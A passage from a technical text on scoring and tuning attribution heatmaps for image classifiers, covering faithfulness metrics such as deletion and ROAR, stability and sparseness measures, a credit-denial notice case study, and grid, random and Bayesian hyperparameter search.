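But neither formula includes the network's output, so the scores measure faithfulness only if the network uses the marked region. If it relies on the surroundings instead, such as the leaf under the cabbage butterfly, a search that maximizes relevance mass would select the settings that hide this reliance.

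One way around this is to create a region that the network is known to use. To compute a score called impact coverage, Gevaert and colleagues paste an adversarial patch, a small image designed to change the prediction, onto the photograph. If the prediction changes, the patch must have affected the output, so the top-scoring pixels should cover it. Impact coverage ranked attribution methods more consistently from image to image than any other score they tested. However, it tests explanations of attacked images, and settings that work well for those may not suit ordinary photographs.

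### The choices inside each score

Anyone using a removal score has to choose a fill value, and Gevaert and colleagues compare three. Filling with the dataset's average colour barely changes a pixel that was already close to average. Random noise destroys the information but adds sharp detail that ordinary photographs lack. Blurring avoids the sharp detail but can leave information behind. The best choice also depends on the data. Wickstrøm and colleagues note that black is a poor fill for images with black backgrounds, because it may leave background pixels unchanged.

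The evaluator must also choose how many pixels to remove at each step. Removing one pixel at a time from a 224×224 image takes 50,176 runs of the network, and Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that changing only a few pixels can have effects like those of an adversarial attack. Removing 224 pixels at a time takes only 224 runs but gives a coarser curve. Each step can remove individual pixels from anywhere in the image or whole blocks, such as the 9×9 blocks used in the original AOPC experiments.

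The user also has to decide when to stop removing parts of the input. Gevaert and colleagues removed at most 15 per cent of the pixels, because images look less like photographs as more pixels are removed. Wickstrøm and colleagues continued until nothing was left, which they call the standard approach. The user can also stop when the predicted class changes.

Finally, $s$ can be the class's raw score (the logit) or its probability, and removing a feature can lower one while raising the other. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the logit of "cat" and 2 to the logit of "dog", giving totals of 3 and 2. The probability of "cat" is then 0.73. Removing the feature lowers the logits to 2 and 0, which raises the probability of "cat" to 0.88. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call such a feature a weak positive contributor and prove that its attribution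 for the probability is negative. The explanation and the score should therefore use the same output, and the class should stay fixed even if another class overtakes it during removal.

### Changing the winner by changing the score

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested how much someone could change the result of a comparison by adjusting these choices. They compared LRP, the plain gradient (which they call saliency) and Kernel SHAP on four image datasets, using the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. For each dataset they allowed three step sizes, three fills (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blur), and attributions with or without normalisation. These options give 18 versions of the score, all based on common practice.

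On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the plain gradient ranked first when the fill was uniform noise, scoring 20.23 against 23.94 for Kernel SHAP and 25.19 for LRP. When the fill was blur, LRP ranked first, scoring 19.31 against 22.96 for the plain gradient and 24.87 for Kernel SHAP.

They then searched for the version that most favoured a chosen method over the others. On a set of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first. On ImageNet, the plain gradient ranked first whichever method they tried to favour, though its lead over Kernel SHAP shrank from 3.79 to 0.45.

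They also minimised each method's score separately, and LRP's result on MNIST fell from 25.20 to 7.86. Some of that drop probably comes from how the score is computed. It appears to be a sum over the steps, so larger steps give fewer terms and a smaller total. The reversed rankings are better evidence, since each one compares all three methods on the same version of the score.

The result qualifies Gevaert and colleagues' advice to choose one sensible fill instead of running them all. They found high correlations between versions of the deletion score with different fills, from 0.75 to 0.87 on ImageNet. But even when two versions correlate highly across images, they can rank methods in opposite orders if the methods score similarly, and candidate settings of a single method will often have closer scores than three different methods.

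As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. For every version $v$ in the allowed set $V$, they rank the $M$ methods from 0 to $M-1$, and then average:

$$r_m = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\frac{\mathrm{rank}_m(v)}{M}.$$

Averaged over the four datasets, LRP had a mean rank of 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and the plain gradient 0.41 (lower is better). The standard deviations were 0.14, 0.31 and 0.30, so the gap between LRP and Kernel SHAP means very little. On ImageNet, the plain gradient ranked first with the original settings and all three manipulated ones, but its mean rank was worse than LRP's, 0.41 against 0.26, so it must have done badly in many of the other versions.

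The mean rank makes it harder to pick a version that makes a method look good, but someone still has to decide which versions to include. The mean rank also depends on which methods are compared, and it multiplies the computation by the number of versions.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

Sundararajan and colleagues recognised that removal scores can't easily separate the effect of losing evidence from the network's response to images unlike its training data. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). As Cai and colleagues describe it, the evaluator computes attributions for the whole dataset, removes the highest-scoring features from every image, and trains a new network on the altered images, so that they are no longer unlike its training data. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the removed features must have carried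 information needed for the task. On this test, many popular attribution methods did no better than removing pixels at random.

Gevaert and colleagues object that ROAR no longer tests an explanation of the original network, because the retrained network can learn to use features that the original ignored. In the three-feature model, a network retrained without $x_1$ would use $x_2$ instead. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, since a cat-shaped grey patch is still recognisable as a cat. Gevaert and colleagues therefore left ROAR out of their comparison.

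Cai and colleagues also point out that ROAR removes features from the highest score down, so it leaves features with strongly negative scores in place. These often carry useful information, such as a body part that the animal in the image shares with another animal but that is stronger evidence for the other one. The new network learns from the remaining features and stays accurate, so the explanation scores poorly.

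One proposed alternative is to keep the highest-scoring features instead of removing them, and to adjust the existing network instead of training a new one. The version that needs the least compute trains only the final classification layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, it was about 100 times faster than full retraining. An attribution method's score is the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the features with the highest attributions and one for removing those with the largest attributions of either sign.

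ROAR ranked the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all below random on three small datasets when 90 per cent of the features were removed. The versions that kept features ranked Integrated Gradients first every time. Cai and colleagues count this in favour of their scores, since Integrated Gradients should be best in theory. This reasoning is partly circular, because a score is supposed to test whether the theory holds. Integrated Gradients also scored only 3.31 on Swin-T, a vision transformer, compared with 21.50 on a ResNet-50, so the theoretical ranking can't be used to validate scores in general.

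Retraining scores are also poorly suited to searching over settings. Each candidate would need attributions for thousands of training images, then a round of fine-tuning for every removal level. The result is an accuracy for a whole dataset, so it can't be used to choose a setting for an individual image.

### How well images agree

A search usually averages the score over a sample of images and picks the best setting. That works best if the images broadly agree about which setting is best. In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) measured this kind of agreement for attribution methods with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychology:

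$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image ranks the methods identically, and 0 means that the images agree no more than by chance.

In one study, researchers trained ResNet-50 classifiers on five datasets and ranked 12 attribution methods with eight faithfulness scores. Some of the scores showed very poor agreement. On a dataset of car photographs, agreement was very poor (alpha = 0.07) for a score that hides the highlighted regions and measures the drop in the classifier's confidence.

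To remedy this, they changed how the network was trained. They added partly masked images to the training data, so that such images would be familiar later, and used focal loss, a training objective that discourages overconfidence on easy examples. Alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36. On a dataset of birds, the share of images for which RISE (a method that hides random parts of the image) had the best deletion score of four methods rose from about 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

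The average gain was much smaller, about 0.07 across all datasets and scores, and some combinations got worse. Gomez and Mouchère also calculated what share of the test images they needed to identify the best method reliably. This share fell from 47 to 29 per cent for methods related to Grad-CAM, but rose from 70 to 76 per cent for methods that hide parts of the image. Accuracy on ordinary bird photographs fell from 76.6 to 73.9 per cent.

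Only someone who can still choose how to train the network can use this remedy. High agreement also doesn't prove that a score measures faithfulness, since a score that always gave the smoothest heatmap the top rank would have a high alpha.

### Why the scores disagree

Unfamiliar images and sampling noise account for some of the disagreement, but the three-feature example had neither. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the disagreement arises mainly because an explanation is faithful only if its claim about the model is true, and heatmaps don't specify which claim about the model they represent.

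They write faithfulness scores in a common form with three parts:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr].$$

Here $e$ is the explanation. Each comparison $\omega$ is an altered input, drawn from the distribution $\nu$, to set beside the original. The rule $\ell$ determines which response of the model counts in the explanation's favour, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results into one number, usually their average. Deletion and comprehensiveness, for instance, use essentially the same rule (a bigger drop is better) and the same averaging, and differ only in their comparisons. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published scores this way and grouped them by the claim they test.

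| Claim about the model | Scores that test it |
|---|---|
| The output depends on the highlighted features | deletion, AOPC, comprehensiveness |
| The highlighted features are enough to produce the output | insertion, sufficiency |
| The attributions predict how much the output will change | faithfulness correlation, infidelity |

ROAR falls outside this scheme because it alters the model and not just the input.

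They also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each contradict the others. Their model has four on/off features and an output of 20 when all are on. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compare three explanations of this output.

| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
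|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best on one score. The first exactly predicts the effect of changing any single feature, but its top two features alone produce an output of only 1. Switching a feature on never lowers the model's output, so the conflict between the scores doesn't depend on an unusual function.

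The proof shows that reversals are possible, but not how often they happen in trained networks. Gevaert and colleagues found low correlations between most of the scores on real image classifiers, which provides some evidence on this question. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that nobody will find the one correct score, and that users should justify their choice of score by what the explanation is for.

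### The credit-denial notice

The case study is credit lending, where the law specifies what an explanation is for. In the United States, a lender that turns down a credit application must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons listed in a notice to a rejected applicant when a complex model makes the decision. It compares the applicant with an approved applicant's profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in risk score among factors such as credit history. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this method always selects the notice with the highest value of a particular faithfulness correlation, so evaluating its notices with that score could never show a fault.

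They first ask whether the choice of approved profile is justified. The notice should explain why the applicant was refused and help them qualify next time, which favours a profile close to the approval threshold. The regulator's examples include a comparison with applicants at or just above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, but its published illustration uses someone at the 75th percentile, in the favourable direction, on every measure.

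Faithfulness is harder to judge when features have a joint effect. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice listing the top two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure was a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

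Scoring each factor by the effect of changing it alone doesn't always work. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero, like $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the three-feature model. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open. Even with a statute, regulations and a stated purpose, they could justify only part of the score, and someone explaining an image classifier usually has much less information.

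### Choosing and fixing a score before the search

The choice of score should start from the claim the explanation will be used to support. Deletion and comprehensiveness measure dependence, so they suit someone checking whether a tumour detector relies on a label in the scan. Someone who wants to show a doctor enough of the scan to reproduce the diagnosis needs insertion or sufficiency. Combining several scores with weights makes sense only if the user cares about more than one claim. Stability and conciseness need separate measures.

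The fill value should match what the explanation treats as absent. Cai and colleagues warn that a mismatch between the fill and the method's baseline can bias the result. This is a problem when the search includes the baseline, because changing the fill with each candidate gives every candidate a different test, while keeping it black may favour a black baseline. It is safer to choose the baseline by argument instead of searching over it, or at least to check that the same candidate wins with a different fill.

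A pilot study can then eliminate scores that are too noisy to use. Gevaert and colleagues ran one on 64 ImageNet images. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha for every version of every score and discarded those below 0.3. They then kept one score from each strongly correlated group. A pilot for tuning should compare a few widely spaced settings of the method, because a score that separates Grad-CAM from LIME may not separate two noise levels of SmoothGrad. It should also include a random heatmap. If the random heatmap does about as well as the real ones, the score can't guide a search.

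If several versions still look equally reasonable, the mean-rank procedure of Wickstrøm and colleagues can be applied to candidate settings instead of methods. This takes a lot of computation, since 20 candidates, 18 versions and 100 images, at about 225 network runs per curve, require roughly 8 million runs, not counting the computation of the attributions.

Before the search starts, the user should write down the formula, the fill value, the size and number of steps, the stopping point, whether $s$ is a logit or a probability, any normalisation, and the number of random samples with their seeds. The final evaluation should exclude the pilot images. Anyone who changes the fill value after seeing the results has added it to the search space and should report it as tuned.

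## Scoring how stable and how concise an explanation is

A faithfulness score evaluates one heatmap of one input, so it doesn't show whether the heatmap would change if the photograph were slightly noisier or the method were run again with a new seed. Stability scores measure this, but researchers use "stability" to mean several different things, and a search that improves one may not improve the others.

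### Small changes to the input

Let $a(x)$ be the attribution of input $x$ under fixed settings, and let $\delta$ be a random change to the input no larger than a radius $r$. Average sensitivity is the mean change in the explanation:

$$\mathrm{Sens}_{\mathrm{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,\lVert a(x+\delta) - a(x)\rVert.$$

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use the largest change instead of the mean. A third score, the local Lipschitz estimate, divides each change in the explanation by the size of the change in the input:

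$$\mathrm{Sens}_{\max} = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\lVert a(x+\delta) - a(x)\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{Lip} = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\frac{\lVert a(x+\delta) - a(x)\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

Lower is better for all three. Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity to the Lipschitz estimate because the gradient of a ReLU network can jump. For $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the gradient is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. The Lipschitz ratio is 50 between −0.01 and 0.01 and 500 between −0.001 and 0.001. It keeps growing as the points get closer, while the maximum sensitivity is never more than 1.

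Software estimates the maximum from a sample of random changes, so it can only underestimate the true value, and the estimate tends to rise as the sample grows. Every candidate setting therefore needs a sample of the same size.

These scores can help choose settings that control how much an explanation averages over, such as SmoothGrad's noise level or LIME's kernel width. Halving every attribution halves the sensitivity without changing their relative sizes, so the user should divide the sensitivity by $\lVert a(x)\rVert$. If the method draws random samples, both runs should use the same seed, or the score will include sampling noise as well as the effect of changing the input.

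### Repeated runs

To measure stability across runs, the user explains the same input $R$ times with different seeds and averages the correlation over all pairs of runs:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r<s}\mathrm{corr}\bigl(a^{(r)}, a^{(s)}\bigr).$$

This score is mainly useful for choosing the number of samples, $n$. If each run equals the exact map plus independent noise with variance $V/n$, the correlation between two runs is about $S/(S + V/n)$, where $S$ is the variance of the exact map across pixels and $V$ is the noise variance of a single sample. If 50 samples give a correlation of 0.5, 200 should give 0.8 and 450 should give 0.9.

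Integrated Gradients uses no random numbers, so it repeats the same numerical error on every run, and the correlation between runs is 1 however few steps it takes. The completeness check can therefore help in choosing the number of steps, while run-to-run stability can't.

A system can also use instability to decide whether to show an explanation at all. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) describe stability in terms of how much the explanations of one prediction can differ, and possibly conflict. Their system, REX, withholds a prediction when its explanation looks poor. On five datasets explained with Kernel SHAP, the probability that REX ranked a good explanation above a poor one ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. This result is partly built in, because the least stable tenth of explanations counted as poor and REX received the stability scores as inputs.

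### Neighbouring settings

For a candidate setting $h$ with a set of neighbours $N(h)$, the user can average the similarity between its heatmap and theirs:

$$C(h) = \frac{1}{|N(h)|}\sum_{h'\in N(h)}\mathrm{sim}\bigl(A(f,x,h),\,A(f,x,h')\bigr).$$

Bansal and colleagues made such comparisons using SSIM as the similarity measure. A high SSIM means that a slightly different patch size, noise level or superpixel count would have produced nearly the same heatmap. This information is more useful for checking a setting that the search has already selected for faithfulness than for making the selection, as the blank tennis-ball maps showed.

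The score also depends on the spacing of the candidate settings. On a finer grid, each setting's neighbours are closer to it, so every setting looks more stable. Comparing each value with values 10 per cent above and below it avoids the problem for continuous settings.

### Choosing a measure of similarity

Whether two heatmaps count as alike can depend on the similarity measure. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues) argues that ordinary vector distances do not match human perception, and compares the top $k$ features instead.

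SSIM and the overlap between the highest-scoring pixels can differ widely. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and explained the same test images with Grad-CAM. The maps looked much alike, with an average SSIM of 0.872. But the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each map had an average intersection over union of only 0.110, or about 100 shared pixels out of 500. Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs, which can have a high SSIM even when their peaks are in different places.

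SSIM suits a heatmap that someone will view as a whole. If the user will report only the top few features, as in a credit-denial notice, the overlap of the top $k$ features is a better measure.

### Sparseness and complexity

Conciseness scores measure whether an explanation concentrates on a few features or spreads over many. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, measures sparseness. With the absolute attributions in increasing order, $|a|_{(1)} \le \dots \le |a|_{(d)}$,

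$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{|a|_{(k)}}{\sum_j |a_j|}\cdot\frac{d-k+\tfrac12}{d}.$$

It is 0 when all features have equal attributions and $1 - 1/d$ when only one is nonzero. Entropy-based complexity treats each feature's share of the total as a probability:

$$H = -\sum_{j} p_j\log_2 p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{|a_j|}{\sum_i |a_i|}.$$

A concise explanation has a high Gini index and a low entropy. For four features:

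| Attributions | Gini index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0 bits |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0.375 | 1.5 bits |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 bits |

Entropy depends on the number of features. A uniform map over a 7×7 grid has an entropy of 5.6 bits, and the same map enlarged to 224×224 pixels has 15.6 bits. A search that also tunes how features are grouped would therefore favour coarse groups unless it computes every entropy at the same resolution. Replacing each cell with the same number of identical pixels doesn't change the Gini index.

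Neither the Gini index nor entropy depends on where pixels are, so shuffling all the pixels of a heatmap would make it unreadable without changing either score. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that detects scatter. It splits the heatmap into patterns from coarse to fine, as a Fourier transform does, and averages their frequencies, weighting each by its strength. This average, called the expected frequency, is high for grainy maps and low for smooth ones.

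Conciseness can help set LIME's explanation length $K$, but only if the user limits how much faithfulness can be lost. A search that maximised the Gini index alone would pick $K=1$. In the three-feature model of the previous section, the attributions $(0, 0, 3)$ have a Gini index of 0.67 and the Shapley values $(2.5, 2.5, 3)$ have one of 0.04. The first is far more concise, but it assigns zero to two features that together account for 5 of the 8 points.

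### Perfect stability with no information

A method that returned the same heatmap for every input would have a sensitivity of zero. Yeh and colleagues point out that this is the best possible score, even though the heatmap contains no information about the network.

Real settings can approach this extreme. One example is SmoothGrad on $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The gradient at a noisy input $x + \epsilon$ is 1 if $x + \epsilon$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Averaged over many samples, this gradient is the probability that $x + \epsilon$ is positive, which is $\Phi(x/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

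| | Plain gradient | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from x = −0.01 to x = 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Attribution at x = 0.5, where the slope is 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Attribution at x = −0.5, where the slope is 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

More noise makes the explanation steadier near zero, but at $\sigma = 1$ the explanation understates the slope at 0.5 and shows an effect at −0.5, where a small change in the input does nothing. As $\sigma$ grows, $\Phi(x/\sigma)$ approaches a constant 0.5 for every $x$. A search that minimised sensitivity alone would therefore choose the largest noise level in its search space.

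The plain gradient's jump is also correct. The function responds to $x$ at 0.01 but not at −0.01, so an accurate account of its local behaviour has to change between the two. The jump still scores poorly on some stability scores that divide the change in the explanation by the change in the output, because the output changes by only 0.01, which makes the ratio 100.

SmoothGrad returns the exact slope of a different function, the average of $f$ over the noise. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe many explanation methods as explaining a smoother surrogate of the network. For the ReLU with $\sigma = 1$, the surrogate has no corner and its slope at 0.5 is 0.69.

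### Does smoothing cost faithfulness?

Yeh and colleagues show that smoothing can lower both sensitivity and infidelity, the error in predicting output changes. They first prove that a smoothed explanation's maximum sensitivity is no greater than the average of the original's over nearby inputs. They then bound its infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\text{smoothed}) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}\times\text{average infidelity of the original nearby}.$$

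$C_1$ is small when the network responds similarly to a given perturbation at neighbouring inputs but the original explanation is erratic. $C_2$ is at most 1, and is small when the explanation's errors at neighbouring inputs have opposite signs and cancel. The bound guarantees an improvement on the local average only if the fraction is below 1. The theorem allows $C_1$ up to about 0.71, but the denominator is positive only when $C_1$ is below 0.25, so the bound is useful only in that smaller range.

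Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. The table gives scores before and after smoothing.

| Images and explanation | Maximum sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient × input | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient × input | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation × input | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

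Yeh and colleagues conclude that smoothing improves both scores for every method and dataset, but their table has ties, and infidelity hardly changes on ImageNet. In the same experiment, an explanation that minimises infidelity directly had by far the lowest infidelity on ImageNet (0.04) but also the highest maximum sensitivity (1.33). On MNIST it did well on both scores.

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust network gets robust explanations without losing faithfulness. For other networks, combining the model with a smoothing kernel makes explanations strictly more robust but can make them less faithful. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures.

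The two results are compatible, since one gives conditions under which smoothing helps and the other shows that it can do harm. The ReLU example contains both cases. At $x = 0.01$, suppose infidelity is measured with changes of 0.5 in either direction. The downward change crosses the corner, where the slope changes, so the plain gradient predicts it badly and has an infidelity of 0.12. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives an attribution of 0.54 and halves the infidelity to 0.06. At $x = 0.5$, with changes of 0.1, the function is linear over the tested range and the plain gradient has zero infidelity. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 1$ includes samples from beyond the corner, so its predicted changes are about 31 per cent too small.

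Whether smoothing helps therefore depends partly on the size of the perturbations used in the faithfulness score. A search that uses large perturbations will tend to select a higher noise level than one that uses small perturbations, even on the same network.

Other faithfulness scores can also get worse. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tests a stabilising step called MeTFA on RISE and Score-CAM, two methods that hide parts of an image. MeTFA made both the insertion and deletion scores slightly worse, lowering the first and raising the second. It greatly improved robust versions of these scores, but the same paper proposed those versions.

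Changing the network can relax the trade-off, but both methods described here require training a new one. The review *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that adversarial retraining can improve faithfulness and sensitivity together. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with a smooth substitute for ReLU, and the expected frequency of its plain gradients fell from 0.390 to 0.202 (in their scaled units) without smoothing the explanation.

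### Guarantees, and what they measure

Ye and Farnia, whose paper appeared at a 2025 conference, prove bounds for a further kind of stability: how much a gradient map depends on the training data. They consider two training sets that differ in a single example. Their bound for SmoothGrad equals the bound for the plain gradient multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(1+\beta c)},$$

where $K$ depends on the network's weights, $\beta$ on the smoothness of the training loss and $c$ on the training step size. The bound shrinks towards zero as the noise level rises. Meanwhile, their bound on the distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient grows in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of input values.

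These are upper limits, so the actual errors need not follow the same pattern, but they did in experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For the two ResNet-50 networks trained on separate data, smoothing at 15 per cent of the pixel range raised the average SSIM of the gradient maps from 0.163 to 0.227, and the overlap of the top 500 pixels from 0.061 to 0.122. Even after smoothing, the maps had little in common. Ye and Farnia make clear that the guarantee also doesn't cover changes to the input.

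Their "fidelity" is closeness to the plain gradient, which is not the same as faithfulness to the network. The plain gradient can mislead, as it did where the earlier one-variable function went flat. Mehrpanah and colleagues also treat the plain gradient as the standard in their "explanation gap". In practice they estimate the gap as the difference in expected frequency between a heatmap and the plain gradient, so two unrelated maps with equally fine detail would have a gap of zero. On a ResNet-50, the gap was 0.130 for Grad-CAM and 0.017 for SmoothGrad. These values measure how much detail each method removes, so a search shouldn't use them as its only faithfulness score.

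Ye and Farnia suggest choosing the noise level by purpose. They recommend smoothing less when debugging a wrong prediction, because the user needs to see the quirks of one network, and more when using a network to discover patterns in medical images, because the findings should hold after retraining.

### Three networks, two rankings

Stability scores also depend on which attribution method produces the maps. In their July 2026 position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting compared three convolutional networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes. They explained each network after epoch 8, when only the final layer had been trained on X-rays, and again after epoch 19, when fine-tuning had adjusted the other layers too. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. Their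 main score is the overlap between the regions highlighted at the two epochs, again measured as intersection over union.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are both variants of Grad-CAM that weight the gradients differently. InceptionV3 looks the most stable under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 looks the most stable under Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's stability score fell from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. All three networks had nearly perfect classification scores by the end (an area under the ROC curve above 0.99), so classification performance did not reveal the difference in stability.

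The evidence for a reversal is weaker than it appears in the table. Tuberculosis makes up 4.2 per cent of the test images but gets more than half the weight in the averages, and InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM is largest for that class (0.775 against 0.617). In an appendix, InceptionV3's average lead under LayerCAM is only 0.019, and the effect is described as negligible. That average probably leaves out the class weights, since weighting the published class scores by how common each class is gives about the same figure. DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ is larger without the class weights, at 0.127.

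ResNet50V2 also comes last both times, so only the top two networks swap places. Elangovan and Ting tested two closely related methods. They report no repeated training runs, so another training seed might change the order. They also measured stability during training, which may differ from stability under input noise or across runs of the explanation method.

A high overlap isn't necessarily good here either. Fine-tuning changed the networks, so a faithful explanation might have to change as well. Diffuse maps also score higher, because large regions overlap more by chance. The expected overlap of two random regions is about 0.67 if each covers 80 per cent of the image, and about 0.18 if each covers 30 per cent. Comparisons between settings should therefore keep the highlighted area the same size for every candidate, for instance by taking the top 10 per cent of pixels instead of applying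 a fixed threshold.

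## Running the search: objective, candidates and budget

After the user chooses a score, software can try candidate settings, score the resulting explanations and keep the best settings. The user must also make several decisions before the first trial, and these can affect the outcome more than the search algorithm does.

### Setting up the search

The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the objective, including the fill value, step size and other choices inside the score.
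2. List the settings to tune, with a range or a set of values for each.
3. Draw a sample of inputs for tuning, and keep other inputs for the final test.
4. Score the default settings on the tuning sample.
5. Run the search.
6. Stop according to a rule chosen in advance.

Random seeds don't belong on the list in step 2, and settings that only control numerical error rarely do. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tuned one such numerical setting, the number of Integrated Gradients steps (10 to 200), as well as LIME's kernel width (0.5 to 30). The search ran 200 trials for each tuned method, using images with a mask marking the truly relevant pixels. The objective was the Earth Mover's Distance, which measures how much attribution would have to move, and how far, to match the mask. This approach makes sense for the kernel width but is riskier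 for the number of steps, because a crude approximation of the integral might happen to fit the mask better than an accurate one, and the search would then select it.

Some ranges need a logarithmic scale. The same search tuned a regularisation strength between 0.00001 and 100. If the software drew values evenly from that range, 99 per cent of them would be above 1. On a logarithmic scale, each factor of ten gets the same share of the trials.

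A pilot run can shorten the list of hyperparameters to search. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) left out LIME's sample count because changing it had no significant effect on accuracy. The study ran a separate grid search for each network, since the published defaults came from ordinary convolutional networks and might not suit robust ones. Methods that hide or alter parts of the image often benefited most from tuning.

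For step 3, the software should score every candidate on the same inputs, so that an easy image helps all of them equally. The number of inputs needed then depends on how much the difference between two candidates' scores varies from image to image. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.1, its average over 50 images has a standard error of about 0.014, and a gap of less than 0.03 could easily be chance. Detecting a gap of 0.01 would take about 400 images.

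If the best candidate does not clearly improve on the default scores from step 4, the user may as well keep the default, which is easier for others to reproduce.

The main cost is usually running the network:

$$\text{runs} = \text{candidates}\times\text{inputs}\times(\text{runs per explanation} + \text{runs per score}).$$

Suppose LIME uses 1,000 altered images per explanation and scoring each explanation takes another 450 model runs. Testing 40 candidates on 50 images then takes 2.9 million runs, or about 48 minutes at 1,000 runs a second. Testing all 40 on ten images and only the best eight on the other 40 images would reduce this to about 1 million runs, a little over a third, but the best candidate might do badly on the first ten images and be dropped.

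The search can stop after a set number of trials, a time limit, or a set number of rounds without improvement. If the best value lies at the edge of its range, the user should widen the range and continue, since a better value may lie outside it.

### Grid, random and Bayesian search

Grid search tries every combination of the listed values. It is easy to reproduce, and the results show how the score changes with each setting. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) used it to tune one parameter of LRP because the aim was to show how much the parameter mattered, not to find the best value with as little computation as possible. Grid search suits one or two settings with a few values each. Beyond that, the computation required grows quickly. Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues (2025) point out in *o-MEGA* that five settings with ten values each give 100,000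 combinations.

Random search draws the value of each setting at random from its range. Its advantage shows when some settings matter much more than others. If only one of two settings affects the score, a 5×5 grid tests five values of it, while 25 random trials test 25. The chance that at least one of $n$ trials falls in the best fraction $q$ of the search space is

$$1 - (1-q)^n,$$

so 60 trials have a 95 per cent chance of including a candidate from the best 5 per cent, however many settings there are. That candidate may still be much worse than the best one if only a tiny region of the space gives good explanations.

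Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to decide what to try next. It fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, which predicts the score at each untested setting and gives an uncertainty for the prediction. The software then picks the candidate with the highest value of some formula that rewards both. A common choice is the expected improvement over the best score so far, $J_{\text{best}}$:

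$$\mathrm{EI}(h) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\ J(h) - J_{\text{best}})\bigr].$$

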